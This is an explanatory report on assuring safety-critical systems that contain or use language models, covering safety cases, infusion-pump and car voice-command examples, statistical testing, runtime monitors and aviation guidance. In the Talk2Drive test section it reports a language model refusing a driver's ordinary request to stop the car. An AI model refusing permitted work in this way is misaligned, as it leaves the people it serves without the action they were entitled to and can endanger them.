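# Language models in safety-critical systems: assuring the component and reviewing the evidence it writes

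## What is safety assurance, and where do language models enter it?

Safety assurance is the work of establishing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in its intended use. Engineers do it for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Examples include flight controls, railway signalling, nuclear shutdown systems, car brakes and many medical devices. Much of the work is writing. A development team records how the system could cause harm, what it must do to prevent that, how the team tested it, and why the results are good enough to put the system into service. A certifier, the authority or accredited body that decides whether a system or its documentation is acceptable, then examines these records.

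Language models are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and generate text in reply to a prompt. A manufacturer can build one into the product, and an engineer can use one to write or check the file.

Testing alone would take too long to show that an airliner's critical systems are safe enough. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) works through the arithmetic for airliners, where a catastrophic failure may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has about an even chance of running another *n* hours without failing. Supporting the airliner figure by testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or about 115,000 years, and 1,000 copies running side by side would still need more than a century. At a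 target of one failure in a million hours, 100 copies would need a little over a year, but only if none of them fails and nobody changes the design in the meantime. So engineers test what they can and get the rest of their confidence from examining the design and how they arrived at it, which produces most of the assurance documents.

### A pump, from hazard to approval

An infusion pump pushes fluid, often a drug, into a patient at a controlled rate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices, and its *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) guides manufacturers on what to submit before they sell one. The problems most often reported to FDA included software error messages, use errors, battery failure, alarm failure, and pumps that delivered too much or too little. Sometimes the manufacturer could not identify the problem.

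Suppose a company is developing a pump to give an opioid painkiller on hospital wards. (The pump and its numbers are invented.) Too much opioid can stop a patient's breathing, so over-infusion is a hazard. The team looks for its possible causes through hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system can cause harm. The common methods differ in where they start. In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), the team takes each flow or signal in the design and applies guidewords such as "more", "late" or "absent"; here, "more flow" leads to over-infusion. In FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), the team starts with the parts and asks what would happen if one failed, for example if the motor driver stuck on. In a fault tree, the team puts the accident, here over-infusion, at the top and works down through "and" and "or" branches to the combinations of events that could cause it.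 STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a control problem. The team looks for commands, including those people give, that would be unsafe in some circumstances. This can reveal harm that occurs while every part works as designed, for example when a nurse enters milligrams in a field meant for millilitres. All of these methods need skill and experience, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even the best can be imperfect.

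The team derives a safety requirement from the hazard. If the flow exceeds the programmed rate by more than 10 per cent, a separate monitor shall stop the motor within two seconds and sound an alarm. The monitor creates a new hazard, because a false trip leaves the patient in pain, so the team goes back to the analysis. This cycle may repeat many times.

Many standards also assign each function an integrity level, a grade based on the function's risk that determines how rigorously it must be developed and checked. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety functions, uses Safety Integrity Levels, and engineers working on aircraft software under DO-178C refer to Design Assurance Levels. The FDA has a coarser scheme for medical device software and generally expects manufacturers of infusion pumps to follow its recommendations for "Enhanced" documentation.

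The team then checks its work. In the scheme that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, it first validates the requirement by asking whether stopping within two seconds would keep the patient safe. Next it verifies that the detailed specification covers the requirement and that the finished pump meets the specification. It must also show that anything in the pump that no requirement called for, such as the unused parts of a software library, does no unacceptable harm. The team does much of this with software tools. A tool whose output nobody will fully check may need tool qualification, which means showing that the tool can be trusted for a stated use. Some of the checking also requires independent review, an examination by people who did not produce the work and whose judgement does not depend on those who did.

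Finally, the company sends its file to FDA in a premarket notification called a 510(k). FDA must decide whether the new pump is as safe and effective as one already legally on the market and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Most new pumps differ technically from their predecessors, so FDA recommends that the company organise its information as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may take another route that satisfies the law. *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps* (Chapman, 2015), a set of slides by an FDA reviewer, quotes the rule that the argument should be commensurate with the pump's potential risk and complexity.

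A standard is a document that sets out requirements. A regulator, such as FDA, is a public authority that can keep a product off the market, which a standard cannot do by itself. An assessment body is an organisation, often private and accredited, that examines a product or its documents against a standard. Other industries divide the work differently. A regulator certifies civil aircraft, but the manufacturer itself qualifies a road vehicle as meeting the applicable safety standard, as Denney and Pai (2022) point out in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*. So if the file covered a car's brakes instead of the pump's stop function, the person deciding whether it was good enough might work for the company that wrote it.

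### Claims, arguments and evidence

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965. They stress that engineers are supposed to start one early in development and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. A safety case written afterwards to justify a decision already taken becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps the product, which the field calls "paper safety".

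In every industry, a safety case is made up of claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the monitor stops the motor within two seconds". Evidence is facts about the system that bear on whether the claim is true, such as test results, proofs and field records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Without it, readers have to guess what a set of test reports is meant to establish. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as a rule that forms a bridge between what engineers know or assume and the claim they are investigating.

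Authors can write all this as prose, but many draw it. The usual notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), for which the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, publishes SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). GSN calls a claim a goal and an item of evidence a solution. Using the shapes as Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, describe them, a five-element argument for the pump would look like this, from top to bottom:

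- A goal, in a rectangle: "The risk of over-infusion is acceptably low."
- A context, beside that goal: "Adult patients on hospital wards, opioid painkillers, trained nurses."
- A strategy, in a parallelogram under the goal: "Argue that a separate monitor stops excess flow, whatever its cause."
- A second goal, in a rectangle under the strategy: "The monitor stops the motor within two seconds when flow exceeds the programmed rate by more than 10 per cent."
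- A solution, in a circle at the bottom: "Report on 500 trials of the monitor."

Solid-headed arrows point downwards and mean "supported by". A hollow-headed arrow links the context, shown at the side, to the top goal. The argument depends on this context and would fail for premature babies or for a patient alone at home.

A reader who wants to reject this argument looks for a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. Perhaps the testers ran all 500 trials on a fresh battery, and the monitor is slower on a weak one. Or perhaps the monitor and the motor controller read the same flow sensor, so one broken sensor disables both the pump's normal control and its safeguard. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause defeats two safeguards they had counted as separate. The diagram shows neither problem. To find either one, somebody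 has to open the test report or the circuit drawing and know what to look for.

### Why engineers want help

A real safety case is far larger than the five-box example. Papers on the subject often cite a size of more than 500 pages and nearly 400 supporting documents, for an air traffic control system. Yu and colleagues take this figure from an earlier survey, but it goes back to Lewis (2009), *Safety Case Development as an Information Modelling Problem*, a chapter in *Safety-Critical Systems: Problems, Process and Practice*. Lewis, who worked for a British company, wrote that a safety case for a large air traffic control system typically has at least 500 pages and some 400 referenced documents, each of which may refer to many more. He didn't name a particular system or describe a count, so the figure is one practitioner's idea of what was typical seventeen years ago and should carry no more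 weight than that. His account of reading a safety case is probably more useful. He wrote that finding one's way along a single thread of argument can take many minutes, and that understanding a complete thread with its evidence may take hours.

Other sources also describe safety cases as large and slow to produce. Kelly (2011), in lecture slides, called them "large, complex, technical and political documents". Yu and colleagues say that creating, refining and maintaining one by hand can take up to several months. Software for writing safety cases has existed for years, but Denney and Pai, who built such a toolset at NASA, found that with most tools, users still had to connect evidence to claims manually and reuse standard pieces of argument by copy and paste.

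People who can do this well are also scarce. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts, who liked safety cases as a way to communicate across disciplines but complained of poor tools, poor fit with the rest of the development process and too few experienced staff. The sample is small, but infusion pump manufacturers also struggled at first. FDA issued its draft guidance in April 2010, and by August the agency was saying that manufacturers' early attempts had not been particularly successful, according to Medtech Insight's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010).

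Long documents are hard on reviewers as well as authors. Reviewers usually know the system less well than its developers do, and they have to find the argument in the document before they can judge it. Yu and colleagues, drawing on Kelly's earlier work, note that this can lead to superficial rounds of review that address presentation rather than the structure and content of the argument. A tool that drafts a hazard table in minutes, or reads 500 pages without tiring, obviously appeals to both authors and reviewers.

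### Three roles for a language model

Thomas and Wagner (2026) write in *Culture Clashes* that recent gains in capability have made it possible and attractive to apply language models to almost every task in engineering complex systems, including safety-critical ones. They expect substantial benefits, but also a significant source of development risk if appropriate safeguards are missing. The kind of risk depends on the job the model is doing, as the pump example illustrates.

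In the first case, the language model is a component of the product. Suppose the company adds a feature that lets a nurse type an order in ordinary words, which a language model inside the pump turns into settings, and the model turns "2 mg an hour" into 20. The error arises at the bedside, after FDA has made its decision, so any safeguard has to act there and then. It affects one patient, and the next nurse to type the same words may get the right setting. The flow monitor from the example would not catch the error, because the pump is delivering the programmed rate and that rate is wrong. A nurse might notice it, or a different kind of runtime monitor might. This monitor would be a simpler, separately assured part that checks the model's output in operation and blocks or overrides it, for instance by refusing any dose above a fixed limit for that drug. If the company rents the model from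 a supplier, updates may also be outside the system owner's control, as Lee and colleagues observe, so the pump on the ward may no longer contain what FDA reviewed.

A language model can also affect the pump's safety without running inside it, for example when an engineer asks it to draft the HAZOP table. The table is then a generated artefact, meaning an engineering artefact (a document or file produced in development, such as requirements, code, tests, hazard analyses or safety arguments) that a language model wrote wholly or partly. Suppose the table is long and fluent but has no row for the case in which a nurse lifts the tubing out of the pump with the clamp open and gravity empties the bag into the patient. Without that row, there is no requirement for an automatic clamp, so nobody designs or tests one, and the safety case doesn't address the hazard. Every test passes. Every pump the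 company ships has the same flaw, which may harm a patient years later, on a ward where no language model is running. A dose limit in the software wouldn't help, because the fluid is no longer going through the pump's mechanism. The only real chance to catch the mistake is before approval, when someone who knows about infusion could notice the missing row.

A model used as a reviewer causes harm less directly. Suppose human engineers wrote the whole file and tested the monitor only on fresh batteries. The company gives the file to a language model and asks for weaknesses, and its review lists none of importance. The model has added no fault to the pump, and its mistake would have done no harm if the tests had been sound. But the tests were flawed, and the file now records a check that in effect did not happen. An engineer or official who sees that record may examine the battery question less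 closely than if the file had recorded no check at all. The opposite mistake, raising unfounded objections, mostly wastes time, though a team that has dealt with many false alarms may read later objections less carefully.

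## Can a system with a language model inside it be assured?

Engineers can assure some systems that contain a language model, mainly those in which a simpler part keeps people safe when the model is wrong. Assuring the model itself is much harder. Existing methods for machine-learning components assume that one company controls the component from training data to final tests, but a maker of cars, pumps or aircraft will usually buy or rent its language model from an AI laboratory.

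### A component that somebody else trained

The existing methods suit a component such as a car's camera for recognising pedestrians. The carmaker writes down at what distance and in what light the camera must find a pedestrian, collects pictures to match, and records where they came from and who labelled them. It then trains a network on most of the pictures and tests it on the rest. If the tests show that the network misses people in wheelchairs, the company can look in the training set, find too few wheelchairs, and add more. The safety case covers a single task, and its argument can run from the data through the training to the test results.

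*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, distinguishes a laboratory's "upstream" work on a general-purpose language model from a carmaker's "downstream" work on its own vehicle. A carmaker that buys in such a model has no say over the training data or the training, and little access to technical details of either. If the model misreads "ease off a bit", nobody at the carmaker can look up which training examples caused the error. The carmaker may be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the company's own examples, but the study cites 2023 research in which fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data had unintended effects.

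Often the company is left with only a system prompt, a set of instructions to the model in ordinary language. Bloomfield and Rushby compared relying on models to keep themselves within rules to having a fox guard the henhouse, a comparison that Feakins and colleagues repeat. Bloomfield and Rushby added that such techniques seem rather effective. The problem for assurance is that nobody can say in advance when these techniques will fail.

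Engineers have faced a milder form of this problem with bought-in programs of unknown quality, which they have long used in critical systems and call SOUP (software of uncertain pedigree). Bloomfield and Rushby say that their approach to AI closely resembles the methods developed for SOUP. But a bought-in library for, say, trigonometry has a short specification, and a tester can compare its answers with the right ones, whereas a language model accepts any sentence as input. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025), which deals with testing for the US Department of Defense, lists factors a tester might have to vary, including the user's experience and workload, typing errors, jargon, several instructions in one prompt, and a false assumption in the question. Ten such factors with three settings each give 59,049 combinations. O'Brien concludes that even for a simple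 system that answers from a fixed set of documents, testing the full list quickly becomes infeasible, so testers have to choose what to test. She recommends including prompts to which the right answer is "no", because the usual training rewards a model for agreeing with people. For the pump, a tester could type "20 mg an hour as usual, correct?" for a patient on 2 mg an hour.

Laboratories also train their models to refuse requests that look harmful. This is often desirable in a public chatbot, but in a car a refusal means the driver gave a command and nothing happened.

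O'Brien warns that small changes to a system can noticeably change its performance, so testers should hold the system fixed during a test and repeat the test when it changes. If a supplier alters its model every month and a full round of tests takes six weeks, the company never has results for the model its customers are using. It can avoid this by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download, on its own computers and freezing the version. This also removes network delays. But the history of the training data is still missing, and Feakins and colleagues point out that such a model is still hard to correct in one respect without disturbing others.

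Response time is a problem even without a network. A conventional control program does a known amount of work in each cycle, so engineers can calculate the longest a cycle will take. A language model generates its answer piece by piece, and a reasoning model first generates intermediate text whose length varies from question to question.

### Thirty spoken commands to a car

Talk2Drive is an open-source system from Purdue University that turns a driver's spoken words into vehicle commands. Whisper, a speech recognition program, converts the speech to text. A language model reads the text, along with a prompt describing the driving situation, and selects a script that operates the vehicle. In 2024, its developers described field experiments with the system. Feakins and colleagues took the published code, made small changes to make it work with other models, and tested it in a sandbox, away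 from the road.

The researchers compared four models on the same 30 commands, ten each for a highway, an intersection and a car park. Someone spoke every command live into a laptop's noise-cancelling microphone, and the models kept no memory of earlier runs. Their baseline was a simple rule in Talk2Drive that picks a script by keyword.

| Model | Average delay, speech to action | Longest delay | Same choice as the keyword rule |
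|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 seconds for the model alone | 105.1 seconds | 19 of 30 (63%) |

A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 86 metres during GPT-5.2's average delay, and nearly three kilometres during the longest delay with Gemini. The researchers also tried Gemini 3 Pro Preview but gave up because it was too slow. They conclude that reasoning models are entirely unsuitable for this kind of work, but two preview models from one supplier are weak evidence for such a broad claim. They are right, though, that a steering function needs a limit on its longest delay, which a good average doesn't provide.

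The last column measures how often a model agreed with the keyword rule, which is an unreliable standard for correctness. For "Please speed up", the rule picks a change to the left lane, and all four models did the same. For "Slow down and move to the right lane", the rule picks only the lane change, while GPT-5.2 adjusted only the speed. A model that interpreted every request correctly might therefore well score below 70 per cent.

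The individual failures are more useful. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The other three models and the keyword rule chose to stop. In the Claude run, Whisper returned no text for the command to slow down and move right, and the model, given the empty input, chose to change to the left lane. In the GPT-5.2 run, Whisper transcribed an English sentence about leaving easily after an event as Welsh, but the model still chose the same parking option as the rule. Feakins and colleagues count acting on badly garbled speech as a hazard in itself, which seems correct because the system could not determine in advance that the result would be harmless in this case.

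The test used only thirty commands, and the researchers say they wanted to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often. Someone spoke the commands afresh for each model, so the models didn't all receive the same text. Whisper got about 9% of the words wrong in the Gemini run and about 17% in the GPT-5.2 run. The order of the models in the table therefore means little, and it would have been fairer to record the commands once and replay them. The refusal to stop came from the oldest of the four models, which is Talk2Drive's default. Newer models may answer faster and refuse less often, but a carmaker would have to run the test again to find out, and again after the next update.

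### What a clean test would prove

Suppose a newer model handles all 30 commands correctly. If its chance of failing on any one command is *p*, its chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that fails on one command in ten has about a 4 per cent chance of 30 successes in a row, so roughly one such model in 24 would pass. Statisticians usually quote the value of *p* at which the chance of *n* successes in a row falls to 5 per cent, and call it the 95 per cent upper bound. This bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very nearly 3/*n*. For 30 trials without a failure, it is 9.5 per cent, or about one failure in ten.

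Bringing the bound down to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. This is practical because a computer can play recorded commands day and night, and at ten seconds each, 30,000 commands take 83 hours. But one in 10,000 may not be good enough. If 100,000 cars each receive ten commands a day, that rate allows 100 failures every day. It falls between what Bloomfield and Rushby call weak assurance, about one failure in a thousand, and modest assurance, about one in a million. Showing one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, and aircraft need a failure rate a thousand times lower than that.

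Aircraft makers need less testing than these numbers imply because they know how their systems work. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the statistical method, called conservative Bayesian inference. If engineers have examined a design closely enough to be 95 per cent confident that it contains no faults, *n* hours without a failure make another 10*n* hours without one likely. Testing alone would support only about *n*. So 10,000 hours of testing can justify confidence in the 100,000 hours that a small new fleet will fly in its first year, and that year's experience then helps to justify confidence in the next. Bloomfield and Rushby see no good way to reach the initial 95 per cent confidence for a trained network, because nobody wrote down its internal rules or can work them out afterwards with any confidence. Researchers have begun to link clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts,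 but Bloomfield and Rushby judge this to be some way short of what assurance requires.

A language model therefore gets credit only for its test results, and some researchers have tried to make those results as rigorous as possible. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, present a programming language for what they call statistical certification. The user defines a distribution of prompts, for instance pictures of road scenes with given weather and manoeuvres. The program draws prompts from it independently, and a person or another program judges each answer safe or unsafe. A standard method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, then turns the counts into a range that contains the true rate of safe answers with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95 per cent. They applied this to Qwen-VL, a model that takes pictures as well as text. For right turns in the rain, the probability of a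 safe answer was at most 10 per cent. Another model, Llava, suggested driving ahead when a road barrier was dangerously close.

Chaudhary and colleagues consider this the strongest guarantee available for such models in real use, because methods that analyse the network itself don't scale to models of this size and need access that suppliers don't give. They may be right, but the guarantee covers only one version of the model, on one distribution of prompts, with one way of judging the answers. If a child is in the road in one scene out of every thousand, the model could get every one of those scenes wrong and still be correctly certified as safe in at least 99 per cent of scenes.

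Scenes in real traffic aren't independent either, since one thunderstorm puts the same hard picture in front of thousands of cars within an hour. The judging can also go wrong, as the keyword rule in Talk2Drive shows. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the test set-up has to reproduce the real environment, with each kind of situation as common in the test as in service, and that the usual AI benchmarks fall short of this.

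Rejecting a model by statistical certification takes far fewer tests than approving one. If a model gives thirty answers and all are unsafe, that is enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is safe no more than a tenth of the time. Approving a model for a job where it may fail no more than once in 10,000 tries takes 30,000 answers. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that properly designed statistical testing might be enough for jobs that pose no immediate danger to life.

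### Putting the trust in a simpler part

For dangerous jobs, Bloomfield and Rushby propose that developers assume the AI will fail and rely instead on simpler parts around it, which they can assure by ordinary methods. They call this the dependability perspective and prefer it to the trustworthiness perspective, under which developers train, filter and test the AI until they are prepared to vouch for it. In practice most designs fall somewhere between the two.

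Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft, flown by an AI, that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks its position, and if the aircraft is about to leave the block, a conventional guidance system takes over and turns it back. Neither safeguard uses AI, so engineers can assure both in the usual way, and the safety case doesn't depend on how well the AI flies. Sometimes a change of plan makes it possible to avoid relying on AI for safety. For example, a driverless shuttle bus needs AI to recognise other road users if it shares the road, but not if it has its own fenced track.

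Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, reaches a similar position on language models in particular. The paper sets out a research programme and contains no experiments. Ferrando argues that it is impractical to verify these models before they go into service because they are opaque, partly random and continually updated, and that regulators may come to require monitoring in operation instead. Certification practice would first have to accept run-time evidence as a proper complement to evidence gathered beforehand.

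A runtime monitor can limit the damage a language model does without detecting whether the model interpreted an order correctly. On the infusion pump, a fixed limit of 5 mg an hour would block the order that the model changed from 2 mg to 20 mg. If the model changed 2 mg to 4 mg instead, the order would pass and the patient would get double the intended dose. To catch this mistake, the monitor would have to work out what the nurse meant, which is the task the company bought the language model to do.

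Perception in cars poses the same difficulty. A monitor can easily calculate whether a lane change would hit a motorcycle alongside, but only if the motorcycle has been detected. If the monitor relies on the same AI to perceive the road as the rest of the car does, and that AI misses the motorcycle, the monitor will approve the lane change. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle to unknown, and never correctly predicted her path.

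The alternative is a crude backup with conventional sensors, such as a radar that triggers the brakes. Engineers can assure that, but it helps only with some accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current automatic braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against side-on collisions at intersections. Automatic braking also stops hard for harmless objects, like a cardboard box. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest borrowing an arrangement from nuclear power, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it when it drifts, and a separate shutdown system stops it if the other two fail. The safety case has to rely only on the shutdown system. The limitation system is meant to make shutdowns rare, and in a car it could use AI.

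#### When the model and the monitor fail together

If a primary system and its monitor each fail once in 10,000 demands, the pair will fail once in a hundred million only if their failures are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore call it simplistic to multiply the two rates. They know of no feasible way to confirm independence and no strong reason to believe in it. Some situations are hard for any system that has to interpret them, so the two may fail together. The best answer is a monitor so simple and so thoroughly checked that it probably has no design faults, and therefore none in common with the primary system.

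In a hypothetical case, a car's voice feature handles 100,000 commands, and the language model picks a dangerous action for 5 per cent of them, or 5,000. A monitor compares each action with the text of the command and blocks those that don't fit. In the workshop, engineers test the monitor with dangerous actions they devised themselves, and it misses 0.1 per cent. If it does as well on the model's own errors, 5 dangerous actions get through, or one in 20,000 commands.

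But the monitor and the model both read the text that the speech recogniser produces, and the recogniser sometimes drops the word "don't". The driver says "don't change lanes", the model picks a lane change, and the monitor finds that the lane change fits the text. Suppose that because of shared causes like this, the monitor misses 2 per cent of the model's errors. Then 100 dangerous actions get through, or one in 1,000 commands. The monitor is still well worth having, as it stops 4,900 errors. A safety case that multiplied 5 per cent by 0.1 per cent would nonetheless understate the danger by a factor of twenty. (A monitor that was itself a language model might share still more of the first one's mistakes.)

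Testing can reveal the difference if the testers use the model's real errors. By the 3/*n* rule, the monitor would have to catch about 3,000 of them without a miss to show that it misses fewer than 0.1 per cent. At one error in every 20 commands, collecting that many would take about 60,000 commands. The monitor will also block some good commands. If it wrongly stops 1 per cent of the 95,000 good ones, there will be 950 needless interventions. The monitor itself becomes a hazard if each of these is an emergency stop on a busy road.

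The refusal in the Talk2Drive test points to a gap in this design. If the model refuses a driver's request to stop, it produces no action for the monitor to check, and the car keeps driving. The monitor therefore also has to detect a missing or late response, and the car needs a way to stop without the model. The keyword rule in that test did select the stop action, which suggests a simple remedy for a handful of urgent words. Unlike a brake pedal, however, the rule still depends on the speech recogniser.

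Counting how often the monitor blocks a command can also make updates less risky. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service that show when a claim in the safety case may no longer hold. If the monitor has blocked 5 per cent of commands for months and the rate jumps to 8 per cent overnight, the supplier has probably changed something. The company can then switch the feature off before anyone is hurt.

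#### When there is nowhere safe to go

A monitor that blocks the model has to do something else instead, and it may have no safe option. A car can usually stop safely in a quiet street but not on a level crossing, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. The painkiller pump can halt and sound an alarm, because pain is rarely fatal. A pump that delivers a drug to keep up a patient's blood pressure may kill the patient if it halts. Bloomfield and Rushby note that even in a nuclear plant, a complete shutdown can be complicated and need skilled operators, and they cite Fukushima.

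Where stopping is dangerous, something else has to take over the function in the time available, such as a conventional autopilot, a second pump running at a fixed rate, or a trained person. A person who has been watching a screen for hours may not be able to take over within a few seconds. If nothing else can do the job, the safety case again depends on the model's own reliability, and tests of a practical size can only support a failure rate of about one in thousands or tens of thousands. That is seldom good enough if a single failure can kill. The designers then have to give the model a smaller job, such as suggesting a setting that somebody else enters.

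### What car standards and aviation authorities expect

For road vehicles, two documents apply most directly to these failures. ISO 21448 covers "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm that occurs although nothing has broken. A voice command that takes 105 seconds is an example, since every part of the system worked as built. The developer has to look for conditions in which a working function becomes unsafe, then change the design or restrict its use. These conditions include low sun and snow for a camera, and anything a passenger might say for a language model. No list of them will be complete, so the developer also has to search for them by experiment. Bloomfield and Rushby say that these experiments are often massive and still incomplete.

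ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety and AI in road vehicles. According to Feakins and colleagues, it has a few short sections on value alignment, meaning that the system behaves in line with human values and what people intend it to do. It suggests adversarial testing, robustness testing, an ethical framework, a specification of values, and reward modelling, in which developers train a model on judgements of its answers. A carmaker that rents a model can do the testing. It can also put a specification of values into the system prompt, though Feakins and colleagues consider this untested for safety-critical work until someone tries it in the particular setting. Reward modelling is expensive, and generally only the laboratory can do it.

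Feakins and colleagues drafted part of a safety argument in GSN to see how much these documents would help a carmaker. The argument addressed the hazard of delayed steering, with one branch for delays caused by value misalignment and another for delays caused by slow response. They could not complete the first branch because they had no settled account of how a safety monitor would work, or the second because their own measurements counted against the claim. They examined only two causes of one hazard and left much else to others, including invented answers and malicious instructions hidden in the input.

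The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts aviation AI into four levels by how much the AI leaves to people. It set out the levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the AI does | A possible use of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Sorting old defect reports for an archive |
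| 1 | Helps a person to find information, analyse it or decide | Suggesting likely causes of a fault to a mechanic |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically while people oversee it | Replying to routine radio calls while a controller listens |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Rerouting a drone that nobody is watching |

The level doesn't determine how dangerous the system is. A wrong suggestion at Level 1 can bring down an aircraft if the mechanic acts on it. EASA wants the amount of assurance to match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the AI, and it says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs training, a workable way to override the system and a role they can realistically perform when things go wrong.

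EASA also wants evidence that the system does its job safely within stated limits. An applicant should be able to explain how it chose and labelled its data, whether the data represent real operations, how it tested the model in abnormal conditions, how it controls versions, and how it will notice if performance declines in service. A company that rents a language model can answer the questions about testing, and those about versions if it has frozen one, but it can't answer those about data unless the laboratory that built the model tells it. EASA suggests that authorities ask early what documents and audit access they will need, and which matters may require independent assessment. With a rented model, some of those requests would have to go to a laboratory that has never dealt with an aviation authority.

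Much of this is still in draft. In November 2025 EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal prepares the industry for Levels 1 and 2, and a second one, planned for 2026, would adapt the general framework to each branch of aviation. In June 2026 the agency released a draft of its technical guidance that extends to Level 3. EASA (2026) took comments on the draft until 12 August and described it as a vector of exploration, so manufacturers should not treat it as a route to approval yet.

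Most of the projects that companies have made public use the language model on the ground. Taylor (2024), in *Lufthansa Technik, Microsoft to partner on AI in aircraft maintenance*, reported plans for more than 50 uses of AI, including language models that analyse work instructions, with the aim of cutting the time aircraft spend in maintenance by 5 to 10 per cent. Lufthansa Group has also described an idea from a company hackathon for using a language model to translate NOTAMs, the notices that warn crews of closed runways and other hazards, into a form that computers can process. A program could check the result's format but could not easily tell if the model had left out a closed runway.

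Lufthansa Industry Solutions, the Lufthansa group's IT company, had the testing organisation TÜV SÜD and the firm Calvin Risk assess its AI Maintenance Assistant, according to Computer & Automation's *How legally compliant is AI in maintenance?* The aim was compliance with the AI Act, which would not show that aircraft repaired with the assistant's help are safe to fly.

The project closest to the question of assurance is a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model, which Lufthansa Group has investigated with EASA under an Innovation Partnership Contract for exploring new technology. EASA (2025) reported, without giving results, that the group presented the work in Cologne in August 2025. The contract is not an approval. If the assistant only makes suggestions, it would presumably belong in Level 1, or EASA might treat it as a maintenance organisation's tool and ask whether anyone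 independently checks its output. Troubleshooting is a sensible place to start because the aircraft is in a hangar, where a delay of 105 seconds is only annoying, and the mechanic can test the suspect part before replacing it. The danger is that the assistant suggests a plausible but wrong cause, the mechanic replaces a working part, and the aircraft leaves with the fault still in it.

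## How good are the hazard analyses and safety arguments that models write?

A mistake in a generated hazard table harms nobody until the product goes into service, so engineers have time to find it. In the experiments so far, models have written hazard tables and safety arguments that look much like an expert's but contain many wrong or empty entries. Few of these experiments measured what the models left out, and most used models that are now two or three years old.

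The research is less solid than its volume suggests. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers from 2023 to 2026, using a search last updated in May 2026. Of these, 29 covered FMEA, 14 covered safety cases and their defeaters, and 10 covered STPA. The main technique in 38 papers was the wording of the prompt, and another 26 discussed ideas without fully implementing them.

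### Hazard analysis

Diemert and Weber (2023) ran one of the early tests in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* They used the ChatGPT version of 9 January 2023, so their figures are out of date, but they went through its answers word by word, which makes the errors easy to see. Their test system was a water heater whose controller switches a heating element on and off to keep a tank at a set temperature. The danger is water leaving the tank at more than 90°C. They made two harder versions by adding valves and a heat exchanger.

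The researchers described each version to ChatGPT in short sentences and then worked through STPA's guide phrases, asking, for example, whether switching the heater on too early could cause the danger. Both are experienced STPA users, and they marked every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

| Version of the heater | Questions | Answers with something useful | Answers with something incorrect | Incorrect words |
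|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 5 | 3 | 11% |
| Middle | 28 | 20 | 14 | 17% |
| Most complex | 44 | 25 | 29 | 36% |

Overall, 50 of the 78 answers (64 per cent) contained at least one correct and useful passage, but 46 answers also contained an error. Only 35 per cent of all the words were useful, and about a quarter were wrong. In the answers about the most complex heater, more words were wrong than useful.

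One question was whether opening the inflow valve too early could overheat the outgoing water. ChatGPT correctly answered no, but its explanation included the false claim that the inflow valve doesn't affect the temperature of the outgoing water. The incoming water is cooler than the danger limit and cools the tank. An engineer who copied that explanation into the hazard table might later dismiss the case where the inflow valve sticks shut and the tank loses its supply of cooler water.

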